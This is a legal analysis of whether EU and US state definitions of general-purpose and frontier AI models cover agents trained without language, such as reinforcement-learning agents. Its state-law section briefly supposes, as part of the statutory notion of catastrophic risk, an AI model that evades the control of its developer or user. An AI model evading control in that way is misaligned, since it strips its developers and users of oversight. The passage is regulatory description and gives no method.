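# Whether legal definitions of general-purpose and frontier AI models cover systems that are not language models

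## The laws and the kinds of AI system in question

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These laws apply to the model itself, whatever product it later becomes part of, so each law has to define which models it covers. The drafters wrote these definitions when large language models dominated the field. These are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them.

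Suppose a company trains a highly capable general agent by trial and error in thousands of simulated environments, never on written text. The finished agent can run laboratory equipment, operate unfamiliar software and manage a warehouse. Today's frontier AI laws could apply to that company, since none of the statutory definitions mentions language. But a system so different from a language model may meet some of the conditions in those definitions and not others.

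### Three laws and what they require

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or border control, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. These are roughly models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The chapter adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) instead cover "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using a very large amount of computation. A foundation model is, in short, one with broad training data and general, adaptable output.

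All three laws sort models partly by training compute, the number of operations spent on training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. The table below draws mainly on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

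| | EU AI Act (model rules) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 13 June 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 |
| In effect | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
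| Tiers | General-purpose AI models; those with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Frontier developers (a model above 10^26 operations); large frontier developers (also revenue above $500 million) | Same as California |
| Duties in both tiers | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Transparency report for each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Same report; incidents within 72 hours |
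| Extra duties in the upper tier | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risks from internal use for the state | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a fee |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

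The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets 2 August 2025 as the start date for the rules on general-purpose AI models but delays the article on fines by a year. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes, but the Commission's powers over model developers took effect on schedule. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's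 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The American laws rest mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 omits the annual audits and compulsory shutdown capability in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York's original act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed that bar (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Large developers must still register before they operate in the state. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties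 start in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

The definition of a frontier model largely determines what the state laws cover, because their other terms depend on it. Both acts address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a substantial and predictable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property damage above $1 billion. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An agent trained in simulation could evade control as well as a chatbot could, but if it is not a frontier model, its developer does not have to give the state a safety framework or an incident report for it.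 This is true even if the developer already sells a covered language model, because these duties apply only to its frontier models.

In both states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a covered model and revenue below $500 million must therefore publish a transparency report but cannot be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

### How AI systems learn

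In supervised learning, people supply the right answers. Doctors might label ten thousand photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious, and training adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. Self-supervised learning doesn't need such labels, because the model predicts hidden or later parts of the data. For example, the model might have to guess the last word of "She put the kettle on and made a pot of tea" when that word is hidden, and the right answer is the hidden word itself. Any text can be used this way, so developers can train on trillions of words without paying anyone to label them.

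In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, may receive a reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. For example, a program that steers a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top might earn one point for every second the pole stays upright. Nobody shows the program a correct move. It gradually learns to keep the pole upright after dropping it many times.

Developers typically train a current language model in three stages. They first train it to predict text, which is self-supervised learning and gives the model most of its general knowledge. They then fine-tune it on sample conversations with good replies, which is supervised learning. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from human preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A system can therefore be both a language model and a reinforcement-learning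 agent. The imaginary agent described earlier differs from current language models because it skipped the first two stages, which train on written text, and learned only by reinforcement.

Several other kinds of system come up in the same debate:

- A world model predicts how an environment will change. Given the view from a car's camera and a turn of the wheel, it might predict the next few seconds of video, and an agent can use such predictions to test a plan before acting on it.
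- A neurosymbolic system joins a trained neural network to explicit rules, logic, search or programs. A network might suggest the next step in a geometry proof, for instance, while a rule-based program checks it.
- Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips that compute with networks of neuron-like units, often through brief spikes instead of ordinary arithmetic. That is awkward for a law that counts arithmetic operations.
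- Brain emulation would be software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a scan of its structure. Nobody has done this for a human brain.

Many biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text, but they don't produce human language. The names for all these kinds of system overlap because some describe how a system learned, and others describe what it predicts, how its parts fit together or what hardware it runs on. A single robot could use reinforcement learning, a world model and a neuromorphic chip.

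The strongest AI systems today are built on language models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed the seven models then at the frontier, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and all seven were language models. The leading labs' newer releases are also language models.

Researchers disagree about how long this will last. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company devoted to world models, after arguing for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that agents would come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, about three quarters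 of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Those answers predate the models of 2026, however, and the leading labs are working on the opposite assumption. Sexton observes that the labs increasingly describe their present work as a transition to superintelligence, and that AI had by then written nearly all the code of two of their agent products. The two views may be closer than they sound, because an agent that learns mostly from experience could still start out as a language model. The definitions would then be much easier to apply to it.

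### Which texts carry legal weight

The binding text is the statute, including its definitions. The preamble to an EU regulation contains numbered recitals that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the provisions. Guidelines rank below recitals. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and a provider who disagrees may have to go to court.

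This ranking matters for systems that are not language models because the wording closest to language models is in the lower-ranked texts. The EU's definition has no language requirement. A recital gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model. Only the guidelines make the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, part of a test, and that test is only a rule of thumb.

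In the American states, too, courts ultimately decide what a statute means. Both state acts open with legislative findings, which serve some of the same purpose as recitals, and under SB 53, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's new office may adopt regulations to implement its act, a power that, according to Cooley, has no close equivalent in California. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, such regulations can have legal force, but they must stay within the statute.

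### Definitions that cover too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the law has no good reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses things the law was meant to cover. Most legal definitions are a little of both. Legislators in this field care about general and possibly dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure and even harder to predict before training. They therefore use proxies that are easier to check. The main one is training compute, which the European Commission concedes is imperfect.

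The Commission's rule of thumb can include narrow models and exclude general ones. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech passes this test despite doing only one narrow job. The agent that runs laboratories and warehouses would fail it if it produced no language or text-prompted images, however many jobs it could do. Under the guidelines, a model's actual abilities override the rule of thumb in exceptional cases, so the transcription model does not count as general-purpose, while a model with general abilities does even if it fails the test.

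The state laws have no comparable correction in their definitions, so their exact wording matters more. According to Cooley, the New York act signed in December 2025 covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The simulated agent would have qualified if its training had exceeded both thresholds. The amended act widened the class by dropping the cost condition, but it also required the model to be a foundation model, so it is unclear whether the agent would still qualify.

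California's legislators knowingly left some potentially dangerous models outside SB 53. In the act's findings, they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that foundation models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They describe this gap in terms of size and do not discuss dangerous systems that are not foundation models, though another finding refers more broadly to the danger from "advanced artificial intelligence systems". A court construing the act liberally could cite that phrase as evidence of a broad purpose, but the system would still have to meet the act's definition.

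## Whether the EU definition requires self-supervised training

The EU's binding definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions self-supervision, the method that gives language models most of their general knowledge, but not language itself. If self-supervised training is a condition, the simulated agent described earlier falls outside the EU's model rules however capable it is, because it learned only from rewards. If self-supervision is only an example, whether the rules cover the agent depends on its abilities. The wording, recitals and drafting history favor reading it as an example, although several published accounts of the Act present it as a condition.

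### The definition clause by clause

Article 3(63) of the AI Act is a single sentence, which the European Commission quotes in full in its guidelines. Its parts, in order, are:

- the broad class, "an AI model";
- a phrase about training, "including where such an AI model is trained" on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale";
- a requirement of generality: the model must be one "that displays significant generality";
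- a requirement of competence: it "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider markets it;
- a requirement of integration: other developers can build it into "a variety of downstream systems or applications";
- an exception for models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Most disputes are likely to concern generality and the range of tasks. The Act does not specify how many tasks a model must perform or how well it must perform them. The Commission concedes that the definition lists the relevant factors only "in a general manner", without criteria that a provider could check, and considers a precise list of capabilities infeasible. The integration clause is easier to meet. The simulated agent would satisfy it if other companies could build the agent into forklifts, laboratory robots and office software.

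### An example or a condition

Under Article 3(63), the model must be one "that displays" generality, "is capable of" many tasks and "can be integrated" into other products. The self-supervision phrase sits between commas and begins with "including where", which normally introduces a case that belongs to a class, often one that a reader might otherwise doubt was included. Similarly, a bylaw that applied to "a vehicle, including where it runs on electricity, that can carry more than eight passengers" would plainly cover a diesel bus. If the drafters had wanted to require self-supervision, they could have written "an AI model that is trained" in that way, to match the other clauses.

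Even if the phrase isn't a condition, it could still have a purpose. A developer might argue that a model that has only learned to predict hidden words isn't yet "capable" of translation or programming, because it has had no specific training in either. The phrase makes that argument harder. This would answer the objection that the phrase seems to do nothing unless it is a condition, when lawyers usually assume that every part of a statute has a purpose. Reading the phrase as a condition creates a worse problem, because it leaves the word "including" with no purpose.

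The recitals support, to different degrees, reading self-supervised training as an example rather than a requirement. Under recital 97, the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics", especially its generality and its ability to perform many tasks. A training method is part of a model's history rather than one of its functions. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that these models typically learn from large amounts of data through various methods, "such as self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning".

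The recital is the strongest evidence against a self-supervision requirement because it lists reinforcement learning, the method used to train the simulated agent. The word "or" suggests that the listed methods are alternatives, and "typically" and "such as" mark the list as illustrative. The list could still fit the condition reading if it describes the stages of one training process, since developers of language models combine self-supervised and reinforcement learning. A recital can't override an article, but the article's grammar also suggests that self-supervision isn't required.

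The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, quotes recital 98 alongside recital 99. Recital 98 treats the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets, as one indication among others ("inter alia"). Under this recital, a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. This describes one way to qualify and doesn't rule out models trained differently. If every general-purpose model had to be self-supervised anyway, the drafters could have given the parameter count alone, but this is only modest evidence because drafters often repeat themselves.

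Recital 99 calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly generate content such as text, audio, images or video. The recital does not mention training, and since these models are only a typical example, other kinds may also qualify. Its examples of content show what kinds of output the legislators had in mind, and they do not include a robot's motor commands. The Commission adds in its questions and answers that a model can be general within a single modality if that modality is "flexible enough". The developer of an agent that produces only actions would therefore have to consider how many different tasks those actions can accomplish.

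### Accounts that treat self-supervision as a condition

Despite this evidence, some authors treat the example as a requirement. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) proposes that models should report how confident they are in their answers. Its summary of the law lists four elements that make a model general-purpose, the second of which is that it "uses self-supervision at scale". This doesn't affect the paper's own argument, which focuses on large language models and similar systems, since these meet that element anyway. But a reader who applied the list to an agent trained by reinforcement learning would conclude that the Act's rules for models don't apply to it.

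The same mistake matters more in compliance advice. Lee and Chaudhry (2024) quote the definition correctly, with the words "including where", in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a guide for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A few paragraphs later they break the definition into bullet points, one of which is that a general-purpose AI model "is trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". A company lawyer who used those bullets as a checklist could wrongly conclude that the definition excludes a model trained another way.

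A similar slip appears in a publication of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The editors' note to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) quotes the definition only from the word "trained" onward, which makes self-supervised training a requirement. This looks like careless shortening rather than a legal position. Burden and colleagues quote the article in full a few pages later, and the test they propose measures only what a model can do. The two editors had also taken part in a separate analysis of the Act's drafts, in which Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues concluded that a definition of foundation models is best tied to their general-purpose capabilities.

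Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, take a milder view. They quote the whole definition and note that it "retains the method of production (self-supervision)". Their own working definition describes a general-purpose system as one built using self-supervision, which they call perhaps its most distinctive feature. This is a reasonable description of the models on the market, but it gives the reference to self-supervision more weight than the grammar of Article 3(63) supports.

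Other readers have noticed how broad the definition is. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), keeps the words "including where" and describes the models by function, as ones that people can deploy for various purposes. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warns that the definition could cover a wide variety of technologies and may lead to challenges before the Court of Justice. That worry makes more sense if self-supervision is only an example, because a firm training requirement would exclude many of those technologies.

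### Where "self-supervision at scale" came from

The phrase "self-supervision at scale" in the EU definition appeared in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford. The paper defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data "(generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. It favours self-supervision because it avoids the cost of human labels and because a model may learn more by predicting parts of its input than by only assigning labels. But the word "generally" and the parentheses show that the paper was describing common practice rather than setting a requirement.

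Two of the Stanford researchers, Bommasani and Liang (2021), explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that their group had considered the name "self-supervised model" but found it "too specific to the training objective". The group also found "large language model" too narrow, and Bommasani and Liang pointed to foundation models for images, proteins, speech and molecules.

The phrase was a late addition to the AI Act. Lee and Chaudhry note that the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not address general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted a position that covered "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that the provider intends to perform generally applicable functions such as image recognition, question answering or translation. The Council's text named no training method, and it relied on the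 provider's intention, whereas the final Act relies on the model's capability.

Critics thought the Council's definition was far too broad. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin warned in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) that the definition might include methods as simple as linear regression, which in its basic form fits a straight line to data. They also cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the draft definition and another 13% were unsure.

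The European Parliament preferred to regulate foundation models, and in late 2023 it had to merge its approach with the Council's. Germany, France and Italy then opposed comprehensive rules for such models, a reversal that could have endangered the whole Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Commission responded with a compromise text. A version dated 28 November appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Council's presidency to the member states. The 28 November definition requires a model that can competently perform many tasks, and it already contains the phrase about self-supervision, introduced by the words "including when trained". The presidency told the member states that regulating such models "ensures that the approach is technology-neutral", which would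 be hard to reconcile with a definition that required one particular training method.

Eight days later, the drafters added the words "displays significant generality" in a new version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which also contained early forms of recitals 98 and 99. In that draft, large self-supervised models "can display" generality, while in the adopted recital they "should be considered" to display it. The drafters also wrote in the recital that the Commission should have the power to update the technical elements of the definition as technology changed, but the final recital has no such sentence.

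The adopted article replaced "including when trained" with "including where such an AI model is trained", which makes it slightly clearer that the phrase describes one case among several. After the political agreement in December 2023, the Commission told reporters that it had wanted a more general term than "foundation model" because in the future "we may have different technical approaches", according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. Drafting papers and press conferences carry less weight than the statute, but neither suggests that anyone meant to limit the class to self-supervised models.

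### The shortcut in recital 98

Even if the definition mentions self-supervision only as an example, training a model that way makes its generality easier to establish. Suppose two models have two billion parameters each. One learned from a vast collection of video by predicting hidden frames, and the other learned from rewards in thousands of simulated environments. The video model fits recital 98, so a regulator can start by assuming that it is general and competent, without testing it. The recital doesn't support that assumption for the other model, so if its developer denied that it was general-purpose, the Commission would have to show what the model can do.

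The shortcut in recital 98 is weaker than the Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because it appears only in a recital, while the presumption is in a binding article. Taken literally, the shortcut would also cover some narrow models. A large weather model, for example, might learn by predicting each day's measurements from those of previous days, which is a form of self-supervision. Yet the European Commission treats a weather model as outside the definition if modeling the weather is all it can do competently. The Commission nevertheless relied on the recital when it set the compute threshold in its rule of thumb, which is roughly the compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

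If the shortcut doesn't apply to a model, someone has to measure its generality directly. Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to do this while the Act was still in draft. The simplest is to count tasks. One proposal they discuss would have covered any system that could foreseeably carry out a broad range of tasks, perhaps ten or more, from an official EU list. No such list existed, and the choice of list could determine whether a system without language qualified. BIG-bench has 213 tasks for testing language models, while the O*NET database describes about 19,500 tasks from human occupations. An agent that runs a warehouse might fail nearly every task in BIG-bench but still do many of those in O*NET.

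Counting tasks alone would also classify too many systems as general, because a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, though badly. Uuk and colleagues therefore considered measuring how well a system performs each task. They also considered adaptability, or how easily a system takes on new tasks, for instance after seeing only a few examples or none. They regarded this approach as technology-neutral, since researchers had found the ability in systems that work with images, video, and virtual or physical environments. Their last candidate was emergence, in which new abilities appear as a system grows. Emergence is hard to predict, and a system that hasn't shown it may still be general.

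The final definition comes closest to combining the first two approaches because it requires a model to perform "competently" across "a wide range of distinct tasks". None of the alternative definitions Uuk and colleagues collected mentions self-supervision.

Burden and colleagues later tried to turn the adopted wording into a test. They reduced 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and compositional expression; conceptualization, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. An assessor would score a model in each domain, partly by comparison with human performance, and combine the scores into one measure of generality. They did not set a passing score. The test does not depend on how a model was trained, but they illustrated it with language models, so applying it to other kinds of system would need further work.

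### The undefined term "AI model"

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model, but the Act never defines "AI model". Recital 97 explains only that a model is an essential component of an AI system and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Commentators have filled the gap with different definitions of "AI model". Burden and colleagues quote an earlier study for the Joint Research Centre, which describes an AI model as a "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of something, used to draw inferences from inputs and produce outputs. Lee and Chaudhry borrow IBM's definition, a program trained on data to recognize patterns or make decisions without further human intervention. A language model meets both definitions, but a set of hand-written rules or a brain emulation copied from a scan could meet only the first,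 because IBM's requires training.

The article doesn't resolve this. If the clause that mentions training is read as an example, the article doesn't expressly require training of any kind, because it mentions training nowhere else.

The boundary between model and system is easier to draw for the simulated agent. According to the European Commission's AI Act service desk, an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, and the agent as a whole is an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The trained network would therefore be the model, and the network plus the surrounding warehouse software would be the system. A developer that sold only the complete warehouse product could still have to meet the obligations for models, because under recital 97 a provider that builds its own general-purpose model into a system and puts that system on the market has also put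 the model on the market.

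## The European Commission's test of compute and language

Article 3(63) provides no way to measure generality, so under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Most large language models meet both conditions. A system that produces only actions does not, but the Commission can still treat it as a general-purpose AI model in exceptional cases. The guidelines do not specify who must prove that an exception applies.

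### The two halves of the test

The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because many companies have to work out for themselves whether the rules apply to them. It calls its rule of thumb an "indicative criterion", in which language includes speech and text, and text includes computer code.

Compute appealed to the Commission because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data, both of which appear in recital 98, into one figure. For a typical large language model, training compute in FLOP is roughly

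6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where a token is a word or part of a word. By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers normally plan both numbers in advance, so they can predict whether a model will pass before they train it.

The Commission based the threshold on eight real models, which it does not name. They have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Seven are language models and the eighth generates images, so the compute half of the test is based on language models almost as much as the language half is. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would become general at about the same amount of compute.

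Even for language models, the threshold matches recital 98 only loosely. The largest of the eight has nearly four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital, but it falls below 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

### From the consultation to the final text

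In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had suggested a threshold ten times lower, 10^22 FLOP, for models that generate text or images. The Commission raised the figure after reconsidering the models it was based on. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of them only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The higher threshold still includes many models. When the final guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack.

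The draft gave models without language slightly more scope to qualify as general-purpose. A model that generated neither text nor images could qualify if its generality and capabilities were "comparable" to those of models that did. The AI Office gave the example of a model trained only on speech, with 10^23 FLOP. Benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks to general-purpose text models, about as well, so the AI Office thought it should also count. In the final guidelines, the Commission added speech to the criterion itself, which made the example unnecessary, and did not replace it with another.

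The legal form also changed. Under the draft's "rebuttable" presumption, a text or image model above the threshold was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, points out that the final definition no longer mentions presumptions. An indicative criterion makes it less clear who has to produce evidence, which a presumption usually settles.

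The final text is dated 18 July 2025, the day the Commission approved "the content of the draft" guidelines. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers them in all 24 official languages but gives no separate date for formal adoption. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on the same subject to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another. These dates are probably mistakes, not signs of a new version, since the firm reports the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission still listed the July 2025 text in August 2026 and does not appear to have revised the guidelines since.

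### Why the Commission singled out language

The European Commission argues that models can use language "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range. Its test still includes those that work from text prompts because they can produce many kinds of image or video, which fits recital 99's description of flexible content generation.

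This is hard to dispute as a description of the models on the market, but it is a weaker guide to systems that nobody has built yet. Knowledge and reasoning don't always need language, since an agent can store what it has learned in its parameters and plan by predicting the results of its actions. An agent without language mostly lacks the ability to communicate, which makes it harder to direct but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks it can do.

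The test also depends only on what a model can produce, not on what it can understand. A robot that follows spoken instructions but responds only by moving would fail. A model can pass even if it speaks badly. In one of its examples, the Commission counts a sound-effects generator as generating language even though its speech does not stay consistent through a brief conversation.

Small design choices could therefore determine whether the simulated agent described earlier meets the Commission's test. If its training exceeded 10^23 FLOP, its developer could make it qualify by adding crude speech, without improving its ability to run a warehouse. An agent without speech arguably still generates text if it operates software by typing commands, because the Commission counts code as text, but it does not if it only moves a pointer and clicks.

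### When a model's abilities override the test

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the criterion is "not an absolute rule". Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model's actual abilities can "exceptionally" bring it within the definition even if it fails the criterion, or exclude it even if it meets the criterion.

Most of the examples in the guidelines are models that pass the test but are too narrow to be general-purpose AI models. One is the transcription model mentioned earlier. Another, trained with 10^24 FLOP, composes music from text prompts that include lyrics. It meets the compute threshold, and it meets the language condition because singing the lyrics counts as generating speech. But it is not a general-purpose AI model if making music is all it can do competently. The Commission says the same of a model that reads text aloud.

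The Commission treats two of its example image models as meeting the criterion, although the criterion covers only images generated from text and both models start from a picture. One sharpens low-resolution pictures and the other fills in damaged parts. The April draft covered any model that generated images, so the reasoning may be left over from that version. The inconsistency does not change how these two models are classified, because they are too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway, but it suggests that the Commission had not settled exactly which modalities the criterion covers.

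The chess and weather models in the Commission's examples fail the test and are also narrow, so judging them by their actual abilities would lead to the same result. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the test but qualifies because of what it can do. A developer or regulator who wanted to apply the override to an agent that produces no language would have only the general wording of paragraph 20 to rely on.

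The word "exceptionally" is therefore important, but it does not appear in Article 3(63). Under the article, any model with the required generality, competence and ease of integration is a general-purpose AI model. The word makes more sense as a prediction that few models will be exceptions than as a demand for unusually strong proof. If general agents without language became common, they would no longer be exceptional but would still meet the definition.

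The Act does use "exceptionally" in Article 52(2), which allows the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on that provider, but it assigns no such burden for a model that does not meet the lower-tier test.

### Who would show that a silent agent is general

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a policy page, tells providers to review their own obligations, so developers make the first assessment themselves. A company with a large transcription model has a good reason to document how narrow the model is, because this frees the company from the rules. A company whose agent fails the test has little reason to investigate how general the agent is, because finding that it is general would bring new duties. The company could note that the agent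 produces no language without investigating further.

The Act requires providers to notify the Commission only of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A developer that did not regard its agent as general-purpose would see no reason to notify the Commission, however much compute it had used, so the Commission might not find out about the agent.

The developer's customers are one possible source of information. Companies that build products on a general-purpose AI model can submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules. A forklift manufacturer that bought the agent and received no technical documentation would have a motive to complain.

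The AI Office would probably begin with informal talks. It has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The guidelines describe the Commission's power to carry out evaluations as a power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. If the Commission formally requested access to a silent agent, the developer could reply that the agent is not such a model, and that the Commission must show that it is before demanding access. But the Commission may need access to show this. The guidelines do not address this problem.

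Without the shortcut, developers also find out later whether a model is covered. A company planning a language model can apply the test before training, since it has already chosen the output and budgeted the compute. A company building an agent has to test the finished agent to learn how general it is. A careful developer would do so before release, because the duties apply once a model is on the EU market. If the Commission tested the agent a year later and found it general, the developer would have been in breach for that whole year, since the definition depends on the agent's abilities, not on a decision by the Commission.

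### Measuring generality directly

The framework by Burden and colleagues is one way to run such a test. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria, though it accepted them as evidence in some cases. In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future.

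Burden and colleagues drew their 14 abilities partly from a psychological theory of human intelligence. They kept only the four domains named earlier, to reduce the work for assessors. Attention and search means finding relevant information or items that meet certain criteria. Comprehension and compositional expression means extracting meaning and expressing ideas. The learning domain includes generalizing from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations. The fourth domain is quantitative and logical reasoning.

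The ten they dropped are memory, vision, hearing, planning and acting, navigation, sensorimotor interaction, communication, emotional self-control, understanding other minds, and awareness of one's own confidence. They explain the choice mainly through the example of sensorimotor interaction, which is vital for physical work but unnecessary for many of the mentally demanding tasks people associate with general-purpose models. They also say a different selection could be defensible. A warehouse agent would need planning, navigation and sensorimotor skill, but none of these would directly raise its score.

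The framework next rates tasks by difficulty, using a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which covers more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Each question receives a separate demand level for each ability. Finding one name in a very long list, for example, might demand a lot of attention but almost no reasoning. A language model assigns the levels by following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its ratings.

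Assessors then give the model the questions and work out its ability in each domain. For logical reasoning, they group the questions by how much reasoning they demand. They leave out any question that makes a higher demand on another ability, so that poor reading, for example, doesn't lower the model's reasoning score. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it answered 80% of level 3 questions correctly, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its score would be 4.

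Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. This becomes impractical at the top of the scale, because checking a question that only one person in 100,000 can solve would take roughly 100,000 volunteers. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions instead.

Finally, assessors can combine the domain scores by comparing their average with a threshold or by counting how many domains reach the threshold. With an arithmetic mean, a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. A low score reduces the geometric mean more, and the harmonic mean most.

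Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 language models, all of them now well behind the frontier. The table gives results for seven.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold reached (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.56 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (Qwen 14B) | 4.13 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
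| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
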